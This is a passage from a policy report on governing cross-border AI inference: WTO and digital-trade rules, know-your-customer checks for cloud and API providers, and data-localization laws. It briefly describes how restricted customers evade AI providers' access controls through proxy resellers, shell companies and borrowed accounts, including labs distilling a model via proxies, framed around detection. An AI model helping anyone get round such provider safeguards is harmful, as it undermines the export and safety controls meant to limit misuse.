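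Later panels have rejected some security defences. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but saw no plausible connection between it and the Saudi failure to prosecute a company pirating Qatari sports broadcasts. In 2022 panels rejected American defences of tariffs on steel and aluminium and of a rule on labelling goods from Hong Kong. They found that the international tensions the United States described were not serious enough to count as an emergency. The United States appealed against these rulings and maintains that each government alone can judge whether the exception applies.

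The EU would probably satisfy this test for its ban on AI services to Russia, since there is a war and Russian organisations could use the models in it. A ban on serving companies that supply the Chinese army would fit the ground for military provisioning. The United States has no emergency with Malaysia, so to justify chip licences for Malaysia it would have to rely on the danger that chips or computing power will reach China. The evidence of smuggling makes that danger plausible. A worldwide order like the June one would be much harder to defend.

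Article XIV *bis* also requires members to tell the Council for Trade in Services about such measures "to the fullest extent possible", and to say when they end. Members need not disclose information if they consider disclosure contrary to their essential security interests. So if the United States relied on this exception for an order like the June one, Canada could reasonably expect it to report the order, but not to hand over its evidence about the jailbreak.

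### Rulings without an appeal court

The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A panel's ruling does not take effect while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can stall the ruling indefinitely by appealing to a body with no members. The United States did this with the 2022 security rulings.

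If Canada won a panel ruling over American restrictions, it would get a legal opinion it could use in negotiations, but no WTO permission to retaliate. Disputes among the EU, China, Japan, Canada and some other members can still reach a final decision, because these members have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitration. So China could get a binding ruling against an EU block on Chinese models, but not against a similar American one. The EU has also had a law since 2021 that lets it retaliate when an opponent blocks a case by appealing.

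This reduces the legal risk of a restriction more than the political risk. Malaysia cannot force the United States to change its chip rule through the WTO, but it can raise the matter at every meeting and buy from other countries instead.

### Digital trade agreements

Several newer agreements have rules written for online services. Members of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) include Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. USMCA covers the United States, Mexico and Canada. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore founded the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), and South Korea joined later.

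| | CPTPP | USMCA | DEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data abroad | Governments must allow it for business, with an exception for legitimate public policy | Much the same | As CPTPP, but a member cannot use the agreement's dispute procedure to enforce it |
| Requiring local servers | Forbidden as a condition of doing business, with a public-policy exception | Forbidden, with no public-policy exception in the clause itself | As CPTPP, but again with no dispute procedure |
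| Demanding source code | Forbidden as a condition of sale for mass-market software | Forbidden, along with algorithms expressed in the code; regulators may ask for a specific investigation or examination | No rule |

These clauses mostly restrain the country where the customer is. Under the CPTPP article that Liu and Lin quote, a member may not require a company from another member to use or locate "computing facilities" in its territory as a condition of doing business there. A Canadian company could therefore serve Japanese customers from machines in Toronto, unless Japan had a good public-policy reason to object.

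The data-flow clause may also help against a supplying country, because it covers transfers in either direction. Under USMCA, a government may not restrict cross-border transfers of information that a company needs for its business. This is the closest any of these agreements comes to banning export restrictions on inference. In June the United States stopped an American company from sending answers to its Canadian customers, which arguably broke this rule. But Canada would probably lose a case, because USMCA's security exception is broader than the WTO's. It lets a government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security and doesn't list circumstances that a panel could check.

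The source-code rules may limit how a government tests foreign models. Weights are not source code in the ordinary sense, and they are probably not an "algorithm" either. A government that only wants to send prompts to a model and study the answers, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, does not need to ask for any code. A government that demanded the training software of every foreign model before release would have a weaker legal case, because USMCA's exception is for specific investigations.

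### The WTO e-commerce agreement

On 28 March 2026, 66 WTO members with about 70% of world trade adopted interim arrangements to bring an Agreement on Electronic Commerce into force among themselves, according to Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT 2026). There are now 67 participants, not including the United States. They want the agreement to become part of WTO law, but that requires the consent of all WTO members, and some have blocked it.

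The group has asked the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, to act as depositary, the official who receives each country's ratification. In July the United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning this, and the United States said the deal was not a WTO agreement (Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026)). Pakistan objected only to the use of WTO institutions without members' consent, not to the deal's contents. The argument continued in October, when the United States criticised Okonjo-Iweala and the EU defended her (Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026)).

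Participants hope to bring the e-commerce agreement into force by mid-2027 (MLex, *WTO members target mid-2027 entry into force of e-commerce agreement*, 2026). Switzerland is consulting on it until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, *WTO*, 2026).

The agreement would change little for remote inference. The negotiators could not agree on data flows, server location and source code, the three most relevant subjects, so they left them out. The agreement does ban customs duties on electronic transmissions between participants, and defines a transmission to include its content.

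### Customs duties on tokens

WTO members promised in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they kept renewing the promise. It expired on 30 March 2026, after a ministerial conference in Yaoundé (World Economic Forum, *MC14 in Yaoundé*, 2026). The US trade office's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) says that 164 members had agreed to extend it to the end of 2030, and that Brazil and Turkey blocked the deal. Three days later, the United States and several other countries promised to keep the ban on duties among themselves (Kanth (2026), in *WTO*). The General Council met in October but decided nothing about the lapsed promise, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

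The WTO moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions may never have covered inference. World Trade Institute (2026) explains that some read "electronic transmissions" to include the digital content, while others limit it to the means of transmission. PwC's *WTO electronic transmissions moratorium expires* (2026) lists cloud services among the things the moratorium covered. If inference is a service, a country that has opened its data processing market would still have to respect national treatment, and a charge on foreign models alone would probably violate it.

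A duty would also be awkward to collect. Tokens do not pass through customs, so officials would have to rely on the companies' invoices. A 5% duty on the contract with Runjian's subsidiary, which covers at least $200 million of tokens a year, would cost the foreign buyer at least $10 million a year. That might encourage the buyer to use a local supplier, but it would not stop misuse, because a hacker needs very few tokens and so would pay little duty.

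### What trade law can add

Trade law can make controls more predictable. Under the GATS articles on transparency and regulation, WTO members must promptly publish general measures affecting trade in services, answer other members' questions about them, and give suppliers a way to have administrative decisions reviewed. A private letter to one company is probably not a general measure, so the United States may not have had to publish the June order. If it issued a rule controlling every model above a stated level of ability, it would have to publish that rule.

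GATS also has standards for licensing. If a country has opened a sector and requires foreign suppliers to get a licence, it must decide on applications within a reasonable time. It should also base its criteria on the supplier's competence and make them no more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service. About 70 members have accepted more detailed duties on deadlines and fees since 2021. These standards exist mainly to help foreign suppliers enter a market, but an exporting government can also apply them to its own licences. For instance, BIS could commit to a deadline for deciding on the Johor operator's application.

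Mutual recognition may be even more useful. GATS lets one member accept another's tests or licences, as long as it gives other countries a fair chance to negotiate similar terms. Britain and the United States already test models together. If Japan accepted their results, a developer would not have to repeat the same hacking tests for each government. Countries could also accept each other's customer checks, provided they trusted the companies and regulators doing them.

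Scholars differ on how far trade law should go beyond this. Liu and Lin want the WTO to defer more to local values and avoid pushing countries towards a single set of AI rules. *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* also supports holding foreign AI to local standards, but warns governments to justify any demand that falls more heavily on foreigners. The two positions would lead to the same result in most cases, but they would differ if a country blocked a foreign model for its political content and defended the block on public-morals grounds.

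The economic stakes may be large. The WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) estimates that widespread use of AI could add nearly 14 percentage points to the growth of world trade by 2040, compared with just under 7 if its use is uneven and productivity grows slowly. For low-income countries, the figures are 18.1 and 6.5. The scenarios differ in how widely countries use AI and how much it raises productivity, not in whether a supplier cuts them off, so the gap does not measure what export bans would cost. But it does suggest that poorer countries have the most to lose from unreliable access.

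WTO law offers those countries little protection. A country that wants assured access to a foreign model would have to negotiate for it directly. For example, the supplying government could promise in a treaty to give a notice period before any cut-off and to continue service for hospitals and power companies. None of the three digital agreements contains such a promise.

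## Finding out who the customer is

A ban on serving Russian companies works only if sellers can tell which of their customers are Russian. Governments leave most of this checking to the sellers, under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, a term from banking.

Suppose a software company in Singapore with 40 employees applies to rent 500 H100 chips from a cloud company and to buy API access from the developer of a closed model. Both sellers need to take the same steps to find out who the customer is, but they have very different evidence.

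| Step | What the cloud company has to go on | What the inference provider has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | A signed contract, company papers, bank details and probably a meeting | Often just an email address, a payment card and a network address |
| Trace ownership | The customer's disclosures and public company registers | The same, if it asks |
| Screen against lists | Names of the company, its owners and its directors | The name on the account, which may be a reseller's |
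| Establish the end use | The stated purpose and the size of the order | The text of each request, but not what happens to the answer |
| Watch for change | Chips in use, hours and power draw | Volume, timing and subject matter |
| Report | Usage records for each tenant | Requests and answers, if it has kept them |
| Cut off | Control of the machines, though the tenant may have copied out its weights | Control of the next request, though the customer keeps its saved answers |

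At $2 per chip-hour, the rental would bring in almost $9 million a year, so the cloud company can afford to have someone spend a week on the application. The API account might bring in $200 a month, and the provider may open thousands like it in a day.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists what a chip seller should collect from a high-risk buyer: the registration number, parent companies, shareholding percentages, directors' names, the intended use, the addresses where the computing will happen and a signed statement ruling out military use. The seller then checks the names against the US Entity List, the Treasury's sanctions lists, and the US lists of denied persons, unverified parties and military end users. Software does this quickly, but its results depend on its data, so it will find nothing on a front company registered last month.

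The seller can check the end use by comparing the customer's stated purpose with its known business. A small biology laboratory that wants a huge amount of computing power should prompt questions. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check's effectiveness as low, because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business explains the order. The inference provider is better placed to check end use, since it can notice when a customer who signed up to translate menus asks about browser flaws.

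The cloud company can still measure how much work a tenant does without seeing any of it:

computing done = peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds in use × number of chips

If the Singapore company ran its 500 H100s at 40% of their rated speed for six months, it would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek needed roughly that many to train V3, using the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token. Heavy, regular traffic between all the chips would suggest that the tenant was training a model rather than spending the six months serving one, which can't be determined from the number of operations alone.

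### How much foreign ownership is too much

Tracing a customer's owners is of little use until the seller knows which owners matter. BIS asks where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not sell. American banks must identify every individual who owns 25% or more of a business customer, plus one individual who controls it.

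These tests can give different answers for the same company:

- If a Chinese AI lab owns 60% of the Singapore company, the company fails both BIS's test and Anthropic's.
- If two unrelated Chinese companies own 35% each, their combined 70% puts it over Anthropic's limit. It may have no ultimate parent at all, so its position under BIS's rule is unclear.
- If a Chinese engineer living in Singapore owns all of it personally, no Chinese company is involved and it probably passes both. Only the bank's test would necessarily produce the engineer's name.

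Ownership is harder to measure through a chain of companies. Say the Chinese lab owns 60% of a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which owns 60% of the Singapore company. Multiplying the stakes gives 36%, which is under the limit. But the lab controls the holding company and can direct all of its votes in the Singapore company, so 60% is a better measure of the lab's influence.

BIS took the second approach in a rule described in JD Supra's *Understanding BIS’s Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* (2025). The rule extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by companies on the list, counting combined and indirect stakes. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, during a trade truce with China, so a seller should confirm whether it applies before relying on a 50% test. Even when it applies, the rule concerns affiliates of companies on the list,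 and most Chinese companies are not on it.

Ownership on paper can also differ from control. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, relays a CBS News report that Nvidia was still selling its most advanced chips to companies that were nominally American-owned but Chinese-controlled. Such an arrangement is now more useful because BIS exempts American-headquartered buyers from its new country licences. A seller that stops investigating when it finds an American parent would miss these buyers.

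### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

The United States came close to writing a general KYC rule for cloud computing. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency* (White House, 2021). The order responded to foreign hackers who attacked American targets from rented American servers and moved on before investigators could identify them. When the Department of Commerce (2021) asked for comments that September, it noted that foreigners were also obtaining accounts to resell.

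The proposal itself, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), followed in January 2024. By then President Biden had issued an executive order on AI, and BIS added a duty to report on AI training. An American cloud company would have had to:

- run a customer identification programme, collecting each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and network addresses, and verifying the identity of the customer and its beneficial owners;
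- make sure that its foreign resellers ran similar programmes, and drop those that did not;
- report to the government, within 15 days, when a foreign customer's job could train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks;
- obey "special measures", by which the Commerce Secretary could ban or limit accounts for particular foreign customers or countries.

Extending the duty to resellers was sensible. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* points out, similar duties already existed in other industries, and the government learns very little from an identity check that stops at the wholesaler. But a company must work out which customers are foreign before it can check only those customers, so Americans would also have had to provide some proof of their status.

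Industry disliked the proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, said it had "fatal flaws" and would harm the privacy of users worldwide and American security. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, shared the government's goal but expected the measures to be ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024). Cloud companies had an obvious commercial interest in avoiding the work, but that does not answer ITIF's objection, since a hacker who already uses stolen cards can also use stolen identity documents.

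In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called customer identification an important step despite its limitations, but they wanted BIS to hold off on requiring the AI reports until allies had adopted matching rules. Waiting for allies seems right given what happened in Jakarta. Neither duty would have applied to Indosat, because it was an Indonesian company renting out its own servers.

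*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final version since. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, which removed the direct instruction to require the training reports. Trump's own 2021 order, the basis for the identity checks, remains in force.

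Even a final rule would probably not have covered a closed model sold by API. Under the 2021 order, infrastructure as a service means a product on which the customer can run software "that is not predefined". An API customer uses the model the provider has chosen and cannot install another. The rule would have covered a customer that rented a server to run its own copy of DeepSeek, even if it sent the same prompts as an API customer.

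Some cases fall awkwardly in between, such as an AI agent that gives customers a virtual computer to run their own code on. But the Chinese labs that distilled Claude through proxy services were using ordinary access to a finished model, so the identification rule would have done little about them.

### The duties that do exist

American companies have a set of narrower duties, mostly tied to the chips, instead of a general rule. BIS has long told exporters to watch for warning signs and to avoid "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing their plans.

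In May 2025 BIS published more specific advice for advanced chips. Its warning signs included a buyer with no record of such purchases before October 2022, when the controls began, and a data centre that could not show it had enough power and cooling for the equipment. BIS also issued a policy statement on computing services that day. As Avellar and Grunewald summarise it, Americans who provide services for training AI models may need a licence if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country. The statement concerns training, so it gives inference providers little guidance.

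The previous administration's January 2025 chip rules went further. In some circumstances, a cloud company was supposed to ask whether its customer intended to export the finished model, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). BIS has since repealed most of those rules.

China's own cloud companies now have American KYC duties as well. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that an exporter seeking a licence under the January 2026 policy must show that the buyer will use rigorous checks to keep prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely. If the buyer rents out computing power, the weights that customers train on the chips may go to someone not listed on the licence only with BIS's approval. BIS is therefore relying on Chinese companies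 to screen Chinese customers for the United States, which they have very little incentive to do well.

The November 2026 rule on rented computing power imposes the widest duty so far to identify customers. BIS requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. This is broader than the headquarters test for a licence. If a Shanghai fund owns 2% of a Malaysian bank, the data centre serving the bank should apparently find that out, but the stake does not trigger a licence requirement. After the May 2026 guidance, Greenberg Traurig had already advised chip sellers to identify customers' parent companies and headquarters before shipping.

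None of these duties is a general requirement for AI companies to identify their API customers. The US also doesn't seem to require AI companies to report customers they suspect of a crime, as banks must. Anthropic promised to report malicious activity to the government, but it did so as part of the deal that restored its models after the June shutdown.

### What banks get for their money

The best evidence on whether KYC stops determined evaders comes from banks, which have had to identify their customers for decades. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system, and probably only about 0.2%. The estimate is old and rough, and it does not count criminals who gave up because opening an account was too difficult. Still, it suggests that the system does not catch most offenders.

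Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested the checks more directly in a field experiment. They sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms across 182 countries, posing as customers who wanted to set up a company. Some of these supposed customers showed obvious signs of corruption or terrorist financing. International standards require firms that set up companies for clients to establish who the real owner is. Nearly half of the replies included no request for proper identification, and 22% included no request for any identity documents. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

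This matters even to an AI company with excellent checks of its own, because the documents it receives from the Singapore company will often come from a firm like these. The experiment also suggests that writing a worldwide standard is much easier than getting thousands of small businesses to apply it.

The US Government Accountability Office studied 11 banks and found that in 2018 they each spent between about $14,000 and $21 million on complying with the main anti-money-laundering law. This was around 2% of operating expenses for the smallest banks and less than 1% for the largest. A similar rule for AI would probably also burden small hosts of open-weight models the most, and they might respond by refusing foreign customers. Banks turned away many charities and money-transfer businesses because one risky customer can cost more in compliance than it brings in.

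In November 2026, the US Treasury proposed changing how often banks collect information on the owners of business customers, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). An AI regulator would also have to decide how often to require ownership checks, because a customer's ownership can change the day after a check.

American law lets banks share information about suspected money laundering with one another. Avellar and Grunewald suggest something similar for cloud companies, because a customer can stay below a limit by dividing its work among several of them. Sharing information would also help AI companies detect API customers who open accounts at three of them under three names.

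### What AI companies check now

Most large AI companies begin with a list of countries where they sell. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other unsupported places in July 2024. A network address shows roughly where a connection comes from, which is enough to stop casual users but not anyone with a virtual private network.

A country list can also differ between a developer and its partners. When OpenAI imposed its block, Microsoft said publicly that its cloud customers in China could keep using OpenAI's models from data centres outside the country. Access to the same model therefore depended on who sold it. For a country list to be effective, a government has to apply it to everyone authorised to sell the model.

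Identity documents are harder to fake than a location. Since April 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations for a government-issued ID from a supported country before they can use some of its more advanced models by API. One ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under such a limit, a proxy network the size of the largest one Anthropic described would need 20,000 people willing to lend or sell their identities. If each charged $50, the network would cost $1 million, which is a serious expense for a small reseller but not for a large AI lab.

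OpenAI also checks some people more closely because of what they want to do with its models. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, lets security workers who verify their identity use the models for tasks that the ordinary safeguards might block.

### How restricted customers get through

Evasion mostly involves putting an acceptable intermediary between the seller and the real customer. The intermediary may be a reseller with many clients, a shell company with only one, or a person who lets somebody else use an account. Each can pass an identity check because it is a real company or person.

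A customer's behaviour often reveals more about who it is than its documents do. A reseller's account tends to produce requests on unrelated subjects in different styles, at all hours. A shell company may have no staff, share its address with hundreds of others and spend far more than its business could justify. With a borrowed account, the payment, the language of the requests and the place of connection may not match. Linked accounts can be identified when they share payment details, send near-identical prompts or switch to a new model at the same moment.

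These signs are not proof, since a translation agency also sends text on every subject and a journalist may use a virtual private network for safety. They are a good reason to ask a customer for an explanation, but not to close an account automatically.

Physical inspection can fail too. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme involved filling a site with non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial numbers, for inspectors to find. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. People prepared to do that could easily produce a convincing company registration.

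The seller's incentives are a further weakness, because it loses revenue when it rejects an account. Avellar and Grunewald propose independent auditors who would check that chip sellers had investigated their customers. BIS would then compare the results with shipping records to find customers the sellers had left out. API sales leave no shipping records, so the only complete record of who used the model would be the provider's own logs.

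### A hypothetical million customers

An imaginary provider has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 100 are restricted. Its check catches 99% of restricted customers and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which is better than any real check is likely to do.

- Of the 100 restricted customers, the check flags 99.
- Of the 999,900 honest customers, it flags 9,999.

The provider now has 10,098 flagged customers. Closing all their accounts would cut off about 101 honest customers for each restricted one. Restricted customers are so rare that even an accurate check, with a small error rate among everyone else, produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

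Reviewing the flags by hand would not be especially expensive. At half an hour each, they would take about 5,000 hours, or a year's work for three people. But the reviewers would need better evidence than the check used, and 9,999 honest customers would have to wait for a review or hand over more documents.

Now suppose that only 2,000 customers want the model's most dangerous hacking abilities, including 50 of the restricted customers. The provider applies the same check only to these 2,000.

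| | Everyone | Those who want the dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Customers checked | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Restricted customers among them | 100 | 50 |
| Restricted customers flagged | 99 | About 50 |
| Honest customers flagged | 9,999 | About 20 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1% | 72% |

Most of the check's flags are now correct, although the check is no more accurate than before. The provider would have only about 70 flags to examine, so it could phone employers, trace ownership and ask for references. The other 50 restricted customers would keep the ordinary service. That matters little if the worry is hacking and the ordinary service has good safeguards. But serving them would breach a blanket sanctions ban like the EU's, so a government that writes such a ban commits providers to the approach in the left-hand column.

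The example overstates how well the check works because it assumes each restricted customer has only one account. Suppose each opened 200, and the check had an independent 99% chance of catching each account. The chance of catching all 200 would be 0.99^200, or about 13%, so about 87 of the 100 restricted customers would still have at least one working account. Banning accounts one at a time therefore achieves little against an organised network, and the provider should use each account it catches to look for others connected to it.

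A reasonable system would therefore check all customers lightly and a few closely. For most customers, it could screen names against sanctions lists and compare the country of payment with the country of connection. It could reserve identity documents and ownership checks for customers who want access to a dangerous capability or whose use is unusually large across all the accounts that appear to be theirs. Unusually heavy use needs to prompt these checks because a lab distilling a model may never ask for anything dangerous.

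It is realistic to require cloud companies to trace every customer that rents hundreds of advanced chips to its ultimate parent company, though not to require the same for every API customer. Far fewer customers rent chips on that scale, and each pays enough to cover a thorough investigation.

### What honest customers lose

False alarms from a check designed to find Chinese companies will tend to fall on customers with some connection to China, such as a Chinese student in Toronto or a Singapore start-up with a minority investor from Shenzhen. Providers can reduce this by using evidence about ownership and behaviour rather than names or languages, and by measuring which groups their checks wrongly flag.

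Identity checks also exclude people who have done nothing suspicious. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have documents from a country the verification company does not support, or run small businesses that are not listed in any online register. A dissident may have good reason not to want her name linked to a record of everything she has asked a model.

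Collecting identity documents creates a risk that they will be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that an attack on a customer-support contractor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs. A breach at an AI company that stored passports alongside conversations would be much more damaging, and the data would attract both blackmailers and the foreign intelligence services that the restriction is supposed to keep out.

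A provider can limit the privacy harm of identity checks by having a separate company examine the customer's document and report only the facts the provider needs, such as that the customer is an adult resident of Canada. The EU's digital identity wallets, which member states are due to offer by the end of 2026, are meant to let people prove single facts like this. But proof of Canadian residence would not reveal that a customer has a Chinese employer, so the provider would still have to investigate ownership for its riskiest customers.

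A customer wrongly flagged by the check needs a way to correct the mistake. The provider should say which fact it doubts, accept more than one kind of proof and answer within a few days. It can keep harmless services running in the meantime. For example, a Norwegian hospital with a confusing ownership record might lose access to hacking tools for a week but could still summarise patients' notes.

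## Requiring inference to stay in one country

A government can require data, or the machines that process it, to stay inside its borders instead of relying on customer checks. Governments have done this mainly as buyers of foreign services, and their data-localization laws are the closest precedent for regulating a remote service by location.

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise its patients' notes. The law could impose one of three duties:

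- Storage: the hospital must keep the notes in the country, though it may be able to send a copy abroad for processing. India's central bank lets companies process payments abroad if they delete the foreign copy and bring the data home within a day.
- Local processing: the machines that work on the notes must be in the country too. Australia forbids the operators of its national health-record system to hold or process identifiable records abroad.
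- Conditional transfer: the hospital may send the notes abroad if the destination, the recipient or the contract meets certain conditions.

Only the local-processing duty rules out a foreign-hosted model completely. But strict conditions can have much the same effect, because a company may keep its data in the country to avoid the paperwork. The Global Trade Law Journal (2024) treats this as "de facto" localization and cites an estimate of 144 localization measures in force worldwide by 2021, more than twice as many as in 2017.

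### Three laws on sending data abroad

| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Personal information and "important data" | Personal data | Government-related data, and sensitive personal data in bulk |
| Restricted destinations | Everywhere abroad | Everywhere outside the European Economic Area, with easier terms for approved countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and people or companies tied to them |
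| How to send it lawfully | Security assessment, standard contract or certification | Approval of the destination, or safeguards such as a standard contract | Security measures for some deals, a licence for others |
| General duty to store data locally | For critical infrastructure operators and some others | No | No |

#### China

China's conditions depend on how many people's data a company sends abroad in a calendar year. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Facilitating and Regulating Cross-border Data Flow* (2024), an ordinary company can send non-sensitive information about fewer than 100,000 people without formalities. Above 100,000 it needs a standard contract or a certificate, and above one million, a government security assessment. Arnold & Porter's *China Data Privacy and Cybersecurity 2025 Year in Review* (2026) notes that the certification rules took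 effect only in January 2026.

Health records are sensitive, so a Chinese hospital that sent even one patient's notes to a model in Singapore would normally need the contract or certificate. If it sent the notes of more than 10,000 patients in a year, it would need the security assessment. It would reach that number by sending forty patients' notes a day for 250 working days.

Chinese companies that sell inference abroad are exempt from all of these procedures when they process personal information from overseas in China and send it back, as long as the processing adds no personal information or important data from China. The studio in Addis Ababa could therefore send its customers' names to Xiamen and get them back in a sales script. The company in Xiamen might lose the exemption if its model used a database of Chinese residents to write the answer.

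The rules went largely unenforced for some years. In June 2026, Shanghai's regulator fined the travel company Ctrip 10 million renminbi for sending personal data abroad without the required assessments, according to DLA Piper's *China's data regulator means business* (2026). The maximum fine for a serious violation is 50 million renminbi or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

#### The European Union

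The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company send personal data to a country whose protections the European Commission considers adequate. For other countries, the company must add safeguards, usually a standard contract. In Schrems II (2020), the EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangement for transfers to the United States because American surveillance practices did not meet European standards. The court upheld standard contracts, but a company that uses one must check whether the destination country's laws would prevent the contract from protecting the data.

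A French hospital's right to use a model in Virginia depends partly on American surveillance law. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) explains that the framework, which replaced an earlier arrangement, survived its first court challenge in September 2025, but the French politician Philippe Latombe appealed the following month. The European Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. If Latombe wins, the hospital will have to rely on a contract and its own assessment.

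The largest test of these rules so far concerns TikTok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined the company €530 million in May 2025 because staff in China could read European users' data stored on servers outside China. In June 2026 the Irish High Court upheld the finding that TikTok had broken the transfer rules, according to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026). But the court cancelled the fine and the corrective order and told the regulator to reconsider them, because the regulator had wrongly refused to look at an expert opinion on Chinese law and had not explained why TikTok's privacy measures made no difference.

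European law treats remote access as a transfer, even if the file never moves. China's 2026 guidelines do the same for car data, covering data stored in China that people abroad can query or download, according to Mondaq's *China's 2026 Automotive Data Cross-Border Transfer Guidelines*. This looks like a precedent for treating access to a hosted model as an export. It applies much better to a foreign engineer who can inspect the model's weights than to an ordinary user, because in the TikTok case staff could read the data itself.

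#### The United States

The American rule, in force since April 2025, restricts data sent to six countries and leaves most other transfers unrestricted. The Department of Justice's *Data Security* page describes the programme as "what are effectively export controls". The rule forbids some deals, such as selling bulk health data to a Chinese company, and allows others, such as hiring a Chinese vendor, if the American company takes security measures. *Justice Department Issues Final Rule Addressing Threat Posed by Foreign Adversaries’ Access* states that companies need not store or process the data in the United States.

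For health records, "bulk" means data on more than 10,000 Americans. An American hospital that sent that many patients' notes to DeepSeek's API would be using a Chinese vendor, so it would have to mask or encrypt the data so the vendor could not read it. A model cannot summarise notes it cannot read, so the security measures would probably amount to a ban. The hospital could still run DeepSeek's open weights on an American server, because no patient data would then reach China.

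The rule also covers data that leaves through a model's answers. In one example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* (2025), the American subsidiary of a company from one of the six countries trains a chatbot on Americans' health data and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. The rule forbids the sale to the parent if the subsidiary knows, or should know, that the chatbot can reproduce the data.

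American law already treats a subscription to a hosted model as a transfer in one narrow case. This rule is easier to justify than the June 2026 order to Anthropic, because the controlled information existed before anyone asked for it. The rule also leaves the company free to serve customers in Canada. To stop resale, it puts conditions on some data deals with buyers in other countries, according to the Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025).

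### Providers with no local office

Transfer laws are easiest to enforce against the company that sends the data, because it usually has an office that officials can visit. They work less well when people send their own data to a foreign provider, as the case of DeepSeek showed in 2025.

On 28 January, Italy's privacy regulator asked DeepSeek how it used personal data, and two days later it ordered a block. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, according to Reuters' *Italy's privacy watchdog blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that the GDPR did not apply to it. But its website still worked there on the day of the order, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, and ThePrint reported that the app still seemed to work for Italians who had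 already downloaded it. DeepSeek did not name a representative in the EU until late May, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026).

In May, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek to either remove its app in Germany or comply with the transfer rules. DeepSeek did neither, so the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Apple and Google had to review the report but did not have to remove the app.

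Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble, thinks Berlin chose the wrong rule and the wrong tool, according to a summary of his argument in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*. Under the European regulators' guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from users has not made a "transfer", so the transfer rules do not apply, although the rest of the GDPR does. Because a notice leaves Apple and Google to settle a difficult legal question, he thinks regulators should instead issue a binding order that the company can appeal, and only as a last resort.

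On that reading, a clinic in Berlin that sends patients' notes to DeepSeek must satisfy the transfer rules, but the rules don't apply to a patient who pastes in the same notes. That reading may be correct, but it leaves a large gap in any attempt to govern hosted AI by location.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act closes part of this gap. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and users of AI systems outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Suppose a company in Dublin hires a recruiter in Toronto, who ranks job applicants with a model running in Virginia. The Act can cover both the recruiter and the developer of the ranking system, even though the model runs outside the EU. The preamble suggests that they must have intended the output to be used in the EU, so a ranking that someone happens to forward to Paris should not count.

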